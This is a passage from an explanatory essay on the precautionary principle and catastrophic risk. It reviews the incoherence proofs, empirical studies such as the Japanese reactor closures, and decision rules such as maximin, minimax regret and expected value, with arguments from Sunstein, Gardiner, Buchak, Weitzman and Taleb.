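Nuclear power shows how the requirements work. One version of the principle that Steel favours calls for phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. A reactor can melt down, so this version seems to recommend closing it. But if the country would burn coal instead, the same version also recommends against the coal, so closing the reactor fails the consistency test. Replacing the reactor with wind farms might pass, as might keeping it open with a higher sea wall and stricter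 operating rules, which would be a significant restriction. The efficiency requirement is then to choose whichever of these costs less. Steel's method avoids paralysis by making officials look for a third option.

There may be no option that avoids both dangers. If the country can neither build wind farms in time nor make the reactor safe enough, officials have to raise the evidence threshold until one of the dangers no longer meets it. Raising the threshold does not work when scientists understand both mechanisms well. Officials could also adjust it to get the answer they want. Steel's rule of taking the lowest evidence threshold that gives a consistent result limits their freedom to do so, but someone still has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and which precautions to consider.

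Another repair is for regulators to weigh the risks a measure would create against those it would reduce, and to reject it if the overall risk would rise. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and John Graham, the official who compared the principle to a unicorn, edited a book on such trade-offs, *Risk versus Risk* (1995). The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz warn that these analyses are often lopsided, because analysts who look for a regulation's harmful side effects may forget that it can also reduce risks it wasn't aimed at.

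Weighing the risks on both sides is the most sensible of these repairs when there are decent estimates for each. With the oil-eating microbe, the regulator could compare the damage from the slick with the damage from booms and chemicals, but would have no good figure for the chance that the microbe spreads. The regulator would then have to decide how much weight to give a danger whose probability is unknown, which is the problem the precautionary principle was supposed to solve.

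### Peterson's proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes, because even a minimal version conflicts with other conditions that a rational decision-maker should accept. This objection does not depend on the side effects of regulation.

Peterson proved two theorems. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, concentrates on the more powerful one, under which nobody can satisfy all of these conditions:

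- **Precaution.** If one option is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, prefer the other. The condition applies only if the two catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- **Trade-offs.** If the chances of the ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe will exactly make up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
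- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Ordering.** The decision-maker can rank all the options, and the ranking never runs in a circle.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the trade-off condition with two gambles:

| Outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second gamble | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

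The second gamble offers less chance of the best outcome and, in return, less chance of the worst. Both average zero, so someone who goes by averages finds them equally good. Now suppose that −10 is a catastrophe. The first gamble is ten percentage points more likely to cause it. If that difference is large enough, the precaution condition says to prefer the second gamble, and the two cannot be equally good after all. (Peterson's theorem needs only rough comparisons of likelihood, but the conflict is the same.)

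Defenders of the principle reject the trade-off condition. Boyer-Kassem points out that Peterson's own account of precaution starts from the idea that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to outweigh. The trade-off condition assumes the opposite, so the contradiction is unsurprising. Steel objects that any figure for how much less likely a catastrophe must become to exactly offset a given loss elsewhere would be arbitrary.

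Boyer-Kassem has two other objections. Peterson's framework requires a list of all possible outcomes, while many people think precaution matters most when there is no such list. The precaution condition also compares options only by their most likely catastrophe. Suppose a team can repair a leaking reactor in two ways. One method would kill the team in five scenarios, each with a 5% chance. The other would kill them in a single scenario with a 10% chance. The condition favours the first method because 5% is less than 10%, even though its overall chance of killing them is 25%. Peterson replied to these objections, but Boyer-Kassem stood by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

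Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since rebuilt the proof to avoid several of the objections. The new version does not assume dominance or ordering, and it allows for outcomes whose values or likelihoods nobody can compare. It covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome each, so the repair team is no longer a counterexample. Instead of exact compensation, it assumes only that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, it would be acceptable to choose the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Even this assumption contradicts the precaution condition. Stewart still assumes that decision-makers can specify the outcomes at least roughly, and doubts that the principle has any interesting use if they cannot.

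Defenders can therefore either refuse ever to accept a substantially greater chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefit, or allow exceptions. Always refusing is hard in practice. Governments that permit air travel accept a greater chance that a deadly new disease will spread around the world, and hardly anyone wants them to ban flying.

Stefánsson shows that two natural ways of writing exceptions into the rule also cause problems. The rule could ignore small increases in risk, say those under one percentage point. If three technologies have a 2%, a 2.6% and a 3.2% chance of catastrophe, and each riskier one brings greater benefits, the rule lets a regulator prefer the second to the first and the third to the second. But the third is 1.2 points riskier than the first, so the regulator must prefer the first to the third, which makes the ranking circular.

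Alternatively, the rule might apply only when the total risk reaches a threshold, say 1%. Two unrelated products, each with a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, would then be allowed separately but forbidden together, because their combined risk is about 1.2%. To apply the rule, a regulator would have to assess every product and policy at once, which no regulator could do.

Steel accepts these results but takes them to show which principles a defender of precaution has to give up. Stefánsson adds that the results do not apply under complete ignorance, where nobody can say even roughly which outcomes are more likely, though he thinks people are almost never in that position.

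Stewart suggests that regulators consider trade-offs first and precaution second. They would keep every option that is best on balance under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then choose the most cautious of those. This avoids the contradiction but gives precaution a smaller role, because the safest option is excluded at the start if no reasonable estimate makes it the best.

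The proofs are a serious problem for anyone who wants precaution to be an absolute rule, but they have less force against the law, which mostly does not treat precaution as absolute. Under the European Commission's guidance, officials should examine costs and benefits, and the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures.

### How often precautions were mistaken

How much harm precaution does in practice is an empirical question. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, one of the Wingspread organisers, collected 88 alleged false alarms for *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They checked whether, in each case, a government had regulated as a precaution against a danger that turned out not to exist.

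They found only four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. In most of the other cases, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the question, or governments had never regulated. Some involved a trade-off between risks.

The 88 cases were all ones that someone had called a false alarm, so four out of 88 does not measure the error rate of precautionary regulation. Hansen and Tickner also did not count a case as false while the science was unsettled, which favours precaution. Their review set trade-offs aside, which matters even more for Sunstein's argument. If a regulation reduces a real danger but causes a greater one, the alarm was true, but the regulation still did more harm than good. The review is good evidence that critics have exaggerated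 the number of false alarms, but it does not answer the objection about side effects.

Swine flu is the most relevant of the four to catastrophic risk. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, but several hundred of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and some died. Whether the decision was wrong depends on how likely a pandemic looked at the time and whether officials could have made the vaccine and waited for signs of spread before using it, rather than on the outcome.

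### Comparing Europe with the United States

If the precautionary principle itself paralysed governments, Europe, which put it in a treaty in 1992, should regulate much more strictly than the United States, which rejected it. Comparisons of the two usually rely on famous cases, and the result can depend on which cases are chosen. Europe looks more cautious on hormones in beef, but a study of workplace safety in the 1960s and 1970s found American rules stricter than Swedish ones.

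In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues drew 100 risks at random from a list they had compiled of almost 3,000. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly. On average across the 100 risks, neither was significantly stricter over the period. They found some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European strictness from about 1990, but for most risks the relative strictness of the two did not change.

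This supports Sunstein's view that governments are precautionary about some risks and not others, whatever principle they profess. It also counts against the idea that adopting the principle leads to regulation of everything. But the study measured how strict the rules were, not how many people they saved or harmed. A simple average also gives minor and major hazards the same weight, so it could hide a large difference in the rules for a few very dangerous technologies. The data end in 2004.

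### The reactors that Japan closed

The best measurement of the harm a precaution can do comes from Japan. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and by May 2012 Japan had stopped all its reactors. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) investigated whether the higher prices caused deaths by leading people to heat their homes less.

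Neidell and colleagues used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 to compare 21 large cities that faced the same national events but different electricity prices. The government regulated household electricity prices, which rose most where power companies had to replace a lot of nuclear power with expensive fuel. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied on nuclear power for 28% of its electricity, but only 15% in Chugoku, which had relied on it for 3%.

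They found that a 10% price increase reduced household electricity use by about 3% after about two months, which fits the time people take to receive a bill and react to it. Each extra hour below freezing raised mortality by 0.028%, and a 10% higher price increased that effect by about 0.01 percentage points, or roughly a third. Price made no detectable difference to deaths in mild weather, as one would expect if cold homes caused the extra deaths. Those deaths came mainly from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to aggravate.

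They attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices, about 19% of the deaths there from temperatures below freezing. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths. Radiation from the accident had killed nobody directly, although one projection put eventual deaths from cancer and other radiation effects at 130. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths by March 2015.

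Neidell and colleagues conclude that the higher prices killed more people than the accident. This claim appears in the abstract of an early version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), but only in the text of the later version. If deaths from the evacuation are included, the accident's toll is about 1,360, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths attributed to higher prices in the cities studied. The claim then depends on the nationwide figure, which assumes that the rest of Japan has similar winters and reacts to prices in the same way. But winters range from about 2,000 hours a year below freezing in the Hokkaido data to about 30 in Kyushu.

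The accident is also the wrong comparison for judging the closures, because it had already happened. Closing the other reactors could reduce the chance of another meltdown, but the study does not estimate that benefit. If the closures caused 4,500 deaths, then, counting only deaths, they would have prevented as many as they caused, on average, by removing a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would have killed 45,000 people. That seems a high estimate of the danger, especially for the newer and better protected plants, but the true figure cannot be worked out from the price data.

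The full death toll was probably higher than 4,500, since the study excludes deaths from the extra air pollution. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that the energy-saving campaigns after the closures also raised mortality during hot weather. Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect from heat, and suggest that the campaigns reduced air conditioning use more than prices did.

Turning off the reactors caused these deaths by raising household bills, so the government could have prevented some of them by subsidising winter heating, or by letting the safest plants run while inspectors checked the rest. Japan's experience is therefore strong evidence for weighing the risks that a precaution creates and considering alternatives before choosing the most drastic option, but weaker evidence that precaution itself was the mistake.

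### Disasters that have never happened

All three studies rely on events that people survived and could count, so they are much less informative about catastrophes without precedent. This gap makes precaution look worse than it may be. Suppose governments take effective precautions against a hundred unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of killing a billion people. There is a 37% chance that none of these disasters would have happened even without the precautions. A later review with perfect information would then classify all hundred threats as false alarms. Yet on average, such precautions would prevent one disaster and save a billion lives.

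A real review would have imperfect information. When a disaster does not happen, it can be very hard to tell whether a precaution prevented it. The harm a precaution causes is easier to find, as it was in Japan's death records. Historical records also cannot include a case of human extinction.

The studies are still useful for estimating the harm that precautions do. Precautions can do harm through higher prices, lost benefits and dangerous substitutes whether or not the feared disaster has a precedent. A government that halts a technology for fear of a catastrophe can expect some of these harms, and the Japanese study shows that they can include thousands of deaths.

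The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that a precaution worked, because someone who banned something harmless could point to the same record. The case for an expensive precaution against an unprecedented disaster therefore needs other evidence, such as experiments on part of the causal chain, as with the antibiotic in *Pfizer*, or accidents that nearly became much worse.

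## Rules for deciding when a catastrophe is possible

A government with good evidence that a technology could cause a catastrophe still has to decide how much to give up to avoid it. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, offers several rules for making that decision. The rules agree in easy cases, but in hard cases the choice of rule can affect the decision more than the evidence does.

### Three rules on one table

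Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology. Deploying it is worth 100 units of well-being if it is safe and −10,000 if it is disastrous. Forgoing it is worth 60 either way, because people can continue to use what they already have.

| | Technology is safe | Technology is disastrous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,060 |
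| Forgo | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the chance of disaster, the expected value of deploying the technology is 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*, or 100 − 10,100*p*. This equals 60, the value of forgoing the technology, when *p* is 40/10,100, or about 0.4%. A government that goes by expected value therefore deploys the technology only if the chance of disaster is lower than that. This is already fairly cautious, since a one-in-200 chance of disaster is enough to rule out deployment. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.04%.

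Under maximin, officials ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of forgoing the technology is 60 and the worst outcome of deploying it is −10,000, so the government forgoes it even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion. To use maximin, officials only have to rank the outcomes from best to worst.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but it accounts for lost benefits. Regret is the gap between the government's outcome and the best outcome it could have had in the same circumstances. Forgoing a safe technology causes a regret of 40, and deploying a disastrous one causes a regret of 10,060. Under this rule, the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it again forgoes the technology whatever the probability of disaster. If a safe technology were worth 11,000 instead of 100, however, forgoing it would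 cause a regret of 10,940, and the government would deploy the technology, although under maximin it would still forgo it.

The two rules can also conflict when the stakes are modest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The chemical would also harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is to add the chemical and lose the lake anyway (−17), so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the regret is 7 for losing a lake that the chemical would have saved and 5 for using the chemical in vain.

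Hansson considers maximin the more precautionary rule because it avoids the worst outcome. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to what a precaution costs. Hansson's example of a dying lake may not support his view, because many people would call treating the lake the cautious choice.

### When forgoing the technology can also be disastrous

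The original table assumes that forgoing the technology is safe, which may be false for solar geoengineering or a vaccine against a spreading disease. A third column covers the possibility that the technology would have prevented a disaster.

| | No disaster either way | Deploying brings disaster | Forgoing brings disaster | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 | −10,000 | 100 | −10,000 | 10,060 |
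| Forgo | 60 | 60 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,100 |

Maximin now ranks the two options equally, since the worst outcome of each is −10,000, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. It still permits both, whereas Sunstein argues in his paralysis objection that the strong precautionary principle would forbid both.

Minimax regret switches to deploying, because the maximum regret is 10,060 for deploying and 10,100 for forgoing. If the disaster from deploying were only half a percent worse, at −10,050, both minimax regret and maximin would favour forgoing. Nobody can compare two unprecedented disasters that precisely, so this difference is a weak basis for the decision.

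Under the expected value rule, the choice depends mainly on which disaster is more likely. If forgoing the technology has a 1% chance of bringing disaster, the expected value of forgoing it is about −41, and deploying it is better as long as deployment's chance of disaster is below about 1.4%. Officials who cannot estimate either probability can still ask which is larger, and by how much. This is the right question even if they cannot answer it, and the other two rules do not include this comparison.

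### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin as a precautionary principle for a limited set of cases. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recounts Gardiner's opening example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would choose B. Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice:

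- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Maximin is a serious candidate only when the probability of disaster could be on either side of the break-even point. In the original table, that point is 0.4%, and officials need to know only whether the probability is above or below it. If they know that it lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, deploying has the higher expected value throughout that range, even though they have no single figure. Sunstein calls this "bounded" uncertainty. For example, a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits lie.

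The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Gardiner thinks climate change meets it, because the costs of stabilising emissions are large but manageable for the world economy. Sunstein answers that countries following maximin would immediately spend enormous sums, with likely results including much higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty. He adds that Gardiner's argument is trivially true if people care little about what they give up, and no longer applies if they care a great deal. The economist Jonathan Aldred proposes reading the condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain can outweigh them. That makes the condition easier to meet, but it commits defenders to refusing trade-offs that governments make all the time, such as permitting air travel.

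Human extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome, but Gardiner's principle also requires that maximin guarantee an acceptable minimum. When forgoing the technology can also bring disaster, no option guarantees one, so the principle does not apply. This protects it from the paralysis objection, but leaves it unable to help with some of the hardest choices.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic excludes far-fetched stories, but it seems to conflict with the condition about probabilities, since anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has in effect given it a very low probability. Sunstein suggests that Gardiner must mean that people can sometimes know a chance is trivial without being able to measure it. That seems right, since people can dismiss the possibility that a new kind of solar panel will end civilisation even though nobody can calculate its probability.

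Gardiner also argues that the principle matches common intuitions, such as those behind buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this, arguing that the varied precautions people take in navigation match those intuitions better than any single principle does.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, he imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that requires a flight there. Under maximin the New Yorker must take the dull job, however unlikely a plane crash is, because dying in a crash is worse than having a dull job. Maximin would also rule out ever crossing a street, because a car might hit the pedestrian.

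This example refutes maximin as a general rule. It is a weaker objection to Gardiner, because the flight doesn't meet two of the conditions. Its risk is well known, and the New Yorker cares a lot about the better job.

Harsanyi instead proposed using expected value in every case, with subjective probabilities where there are no statistics. Someone with no evidence about the probabilities would treat the possibilities as equally likely. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that this method gives the same answers as Gardiner's principle wherever that principle applies, and also works in other cases. In the original table, if the chance of disaster is 50%, deploying the technology has an expected value of −4,950, so the government forgoes it.

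When every possibility is given an equal probability, the result depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list is only "safe" and "disastrous", disaster gets 50%. An engineer who lists a thousand ways the technology could turn out, one of them disastrous, would give disaster 0.1% and deploy, without knowing any more about the technology. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real uncertainty as if the odds were known, as they are in a casino.

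### Sunstein's two replacements

In 2006 Sunstein proposed two narrower principles to replace the strong precautionary principle. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle covers very bad worst cases, and the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle covers decisions that nobody can undo.

The modest form of the catastrophic harm principle requires regulators to count a catastrophe at its full expected value, even when it is unlikely. This is ordinary expected-value analysis, but it would change many decisions because officials tend to ignore small probabilities. They may also underestimate the loss by leaving out a disaster's later effects, such as panic or economic collapse.

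The risk-averse form allows regulators to give up more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as homeowners do when they buy insurance. A family with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a $300,000 house has an expected loss of $300 and may sensibly pay $500 for cover. In the original table, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 0.2% would deploy the technology under the modest form, since the expected value is about 80. If the government were risk-averse enough to count the disaster as three times as bad, the value would fall to about 40 and it would forgo the technology. The risk-averse form does not settle how far beyond the expected loss regulators should go, and if there is no limit, the principle becomes maximin.

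The Irreversible Harm principle is meant to give decision-makers time to learn. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to know more later, a reversible option has extra value, even if they are not risk-averse. For example, a country that leaves a rainforest standing can still cut it down in ten years, but it would have very little chance of restoring the forest afterward.

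Suppose a technology is again worth 100 if safe and −10,000 if disastrous, giving it up is now worth 0, and the chance of disaster is 1%. The government can also wait until researchers find out whether the technology is safe, but waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 | −1 |
| Never deploy | | 0 |
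| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 − 10 | 89 |

If the government could not wait, it would narrowly reject a technology that is 99% likely to be beneficial. Waiting lets it keep nearly all of the benefit and avoid the disaster. This is the best argument for using precaution to delay a technology instead of banning it permanently, and it does not depend on any special fear of catastrophe.

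The value of waiting depends on learning something. If the research would reveal a real danger only half the time and would never raise a false alarm, the government would still run a 0.5% risk of disaster after waiting, and the value of waiting would fall from 89 to 39. The research has to reveal a real danger at least 11% of the time for waiting to be as good as never deploying. It might do so less often if the danger shows up only when people use the technology on a large scale, as could happen with the oil-eating microbe.

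Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. Chisholm and Clarke note that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that waits to cut emissions cannot undo the warming. Sunstein notes that delaying regulation during a pandemic can lead to many deaths, and that officials who want to wait because they lack information also cannot calculate how much harm the delay will do. The principle therefore favours the option that is easier to reverse, which may be the new technology. For example, a country can withdraw a vaccine a month after approving it, although it cannot undo the vaccinations already given.

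### Maximin when nobody knows the odds

Sunstein returned to maximin in the 2024 paper, which is about uncertainty in the technical sense, often called *Knightian uncertainty* after the economist Frank Knight. He thinks pure cases are rare in regulation but do occur, and that AI may be one. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

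Economists such as Milton Friedman have denied that people ever face uncertainty without probabilities, because people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strange noises also imply probabilities, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. For the same reason, he rejects the standard complaint that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Refusing a flight to Chicago because of its small known risk would show extreme caution, but avoiding the worst case when the probabilities are unknown does not.

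Sunstein still finds three problems with maximin. One is that eliminating the worst case may impose high costs and risks. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards with known probabilities of up to 90%. Under maximin it would spend heavily on the potential catastrophes, perhaps leaving nothing for extremely bad events that were almost certain to happen. Some of the money might go on hazards that would never have happened anyway.

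Another problem is that regulators who think only about worst cases overlook large benefits, including what Sunstein calls "miracles". Eliminating the worst cases from AI, he writes, would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst, compared with a ban. Maximin requires the ban, although a country can easily afford to lose $10 million. Sunstein suggests that in such a case regulators might even use *maximax*, which picks the option with the best possible outcome.

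The remaining problem is that a precaution may create new dangers whose probability is also unknown. These dangers can produce the tie shown in the table with two disasters, or make the precaution's worst case worse than any other option's.

Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases. He recommends a rough cost-benefit comparison that uses the size of the outcomes without their probabilities. Officials should consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by eliminating it. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, neither option has much greater benefits, and the precaution does not cause very large losses. This approach keeps Gardiner's main idea but relaxes the requirement that people care little about the gains.

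Sunstein has no rule for the hardest cases. Although he is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, he thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He offers this as a judgment that decision theory cannot supply. Such measures let people "sleep better at night", and he accepts that some will turn out to have been unnecessary.

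### Whether catastrophes deserve extra weight

A 1% chance of losing a million lives has the same expected loss as the certain loss of 10,000. Several philosophers think governments should treat the chance of catastrophe as worse, for moral reasons.

The philosopher Simon Caney argues that severe climate change could violate the basic rights of very many people, while rich countries could cut emissions without violating anyone's. Most of the benefits of continued emissions go to the people who choose to take the risk, while most of the danger falls on poor people who do not. Caney concludes that governments must take the option that avoids the rights violations, whatever their probability. The argument is strong when one option is free of such violations, but it does not help when forgoing a technology could also lead to deaths, unless rights against being harmed count for more than rights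 to protection.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that policies that mainly affect future people should be very cautious, because nobody can ask those people for permission to take risks. The argument starts from the claim that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes. Of two people with the same talent and tastes, one may study music in the hope of a brilliant career while the other chooses law because it is safer, and neither is irrational. When people choose for someone whose attitude to risk they do not know, Buchak argues, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver who discovers broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but does not need it to repair the seatbelts and arrive late.

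Buchak compares two climate policies. Unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of drastic warming, and strict limits reduce that to 1%. For future people, drastic warming has a value of −10,000 under either policy. Without it, their lives have a value of 500 if emissions are unrestricted and 0 under the limits. The expected value is −25 for unrestricted emissions and −100 for the limits, so unrestricted emissions are better by that measure. Buchak then gives the worst 1% of outcomes 2.5% of the weight, and the worst 5% of outcomes 12%. With these weights, unrestricted emissions are worth about −760 and the limits about −250, so the limits are clearly better.

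Buchak rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of a good outcome. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that caution about risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than pessimism about unknown probabilities.

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon bases a further argument on what the present generation owes to later ones. If it takes precautions against a climate catastrophe and they turn out to be unnecessary, it has spent money that it could have put to better use. If it takes no precautions and the catastrophe happens, later generations may struggle to survive. McKinnon argues that no generation may impose conditions that it could not accept itself and that would make justice impossible.

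The arguments from consent and from later generations apply better to a catastrophe that leaves people living in a ruined world than to human extinction. Buchak's future people suffer the warming and can object that they never consented to it. Extinction would leave no future people to object, so the argument from consent would have to rest on the people alive at the time, most of whom have not consented either. If it is also bad that later generations never exist, that makes the loss larger but does not change how much extra weight to give it.

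Buchak also admits having no explanation for an asymmetry in the theory. A person who ends up in a bad situation can complain that others took too much risk on their behalf, but a person who missed a great benefit cannot complain that others took too little. This seems natural in the seatbelt case, where the passengers lose only a few minutes, but less natural when people lose a cure for the disease that is killing them.

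The most direct objection to giving disasters extra weight is that more people die on average. Suppose a government has the money either to remove a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, or to prevent 15,000 certain deaths from heart disease. The disaster risk amounts to 10,000 deaths on average. If the government counts those deaths double, it will remove the risk, and on average 5,000 more people will die than if it had prevented the heart disease deaths. The heart patients' families could fairly ask why deaths that come one at a time should count for less. The damage a disaster does to hospitals, governments and trust belongs in the estimate of how bad it would be, and anyone who includes it there and then adds extra weight for it may be counting it twice.

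Defenders can better reply that averages matter most when a gamble is repeated. A government that makes thousands of small decisions by expected value can be fairly confident of doing well overall, because the losses and gains roughly even out. After extinction, there would be no later decisions to make up for the loss. This is a reason to doubt that expected value captures everything that matters, but it does not show how much extra weight extinction should get.

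In the original table, Buchak's weights would lower the break-even probability from about 0.4% to about 0.16%. Estimates of the probability of an unprecedented disaster can differ by much more than that, so a government's choice of estimate will often matter more than whether it adopts Buchak's weights.

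## How likely a catastrophe must be before it counts

Before officials can apply any decision rule, they have to decide which possible disasters to take seriously. The harm threshold doesn't help them do this, because any scenario in which the world ends meets it, however implausible. If officials require no evidence, any imaginable disaster will justify any measure. But if they require their usual evidence, such as past accidents or sick workers, an unprecedented catastrophe may not qualify until it is under way.

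### Reasons to count very small probabilities

Bostrom's argument starts from the size of the loss. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each of them lives for a century, about 10 million billion people could still be born. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that, on these assumptions, reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The figure depends on counting people who will never exist if humanity dies out. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction is worth about 80 lives.

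The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change in 2009 by considering how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose there is a one-in-10 chance of losing $10 billion, a one-in-100 chance of losing $100 billion, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. This distribution is *fat-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the expected loss would be about $1.1 billion.

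Weitzman argued that scientists have too little data on how the climate responds to greenhouse gases to rule out extreme warming, so the probability falls slowly as the warming considered gets more extreme. If the harm also grows without limit as people lose everything they live on, the expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no answer. The economist William Nordhaus objected that anyone who accepted this would have to worry endlessly about every remote disaster. Weitzman agreed that analysts can avoid an infinite expected loss by capping the worst possible loss. But the result then depends heavily on the cap, and nobody has good evidence for where to set it.

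### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make the most uncompromising case for counting small probabilities. They distinguish ordinary harm from *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler can recover from losing half his money, but not from losing all of it, because he has nothing left to bet.

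Taleb and colleagues argue in part that small risks of ruin accumulate. If an activity carries a 0.1% risk of ruin each year, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Within a thousand years it is about 63%, and it continues to rise toward certainty. Each year's risk looks reasonable, and the reasons for accepting it this year will apply again next year. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

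This follows only if the exposure continues and the risk does not shrink. If engineers learn enough to halve the 0.1% risk every year, the total stays below 0.2% forever. The calculation is a good reason to judge the risk of a whole programme instead of one year of it, but it does not mean that a single experiment with a tiny risk is certain to end in disaster.

The other part of the argument is that ruin is infinitely bad because its effects last forever. Any nonzero chance of infinite harm therefore outweighs every finite benefit. But a 1% chance of infinite loss then has the same expected value as a 50% chance, so expected value gives no reason to prefer a fairly safe option to a reckless one. It also gives no reason to choose either way when forgoing a technology carries some risk of ruin too.

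Taleb and colleagues limit the principle to harms that can spread through a whole system, so that it doesn't ban everything. They think theory can often show whether a harm could spread even when nobody can calculate its probability. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough for nuclear power used on a small scale, because its accidents are local. But they would require makers of genetically modified crops to show with near-certainty that the crops are safe, because the crops can cross with wild plants and enter most people's food.

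Asking whether a harm can spread is useful and explains why a leaking reactor and an escaped virus call for different rules. But many garden plants have spread across continents without threatening humanity, so a regulator would still need a reason to think that the modified crop could cause ruin.

### The comparison with Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply is that there might also be a god who punishes believers. If any possibility counts, this one does too, and the argument no longer favours belief.

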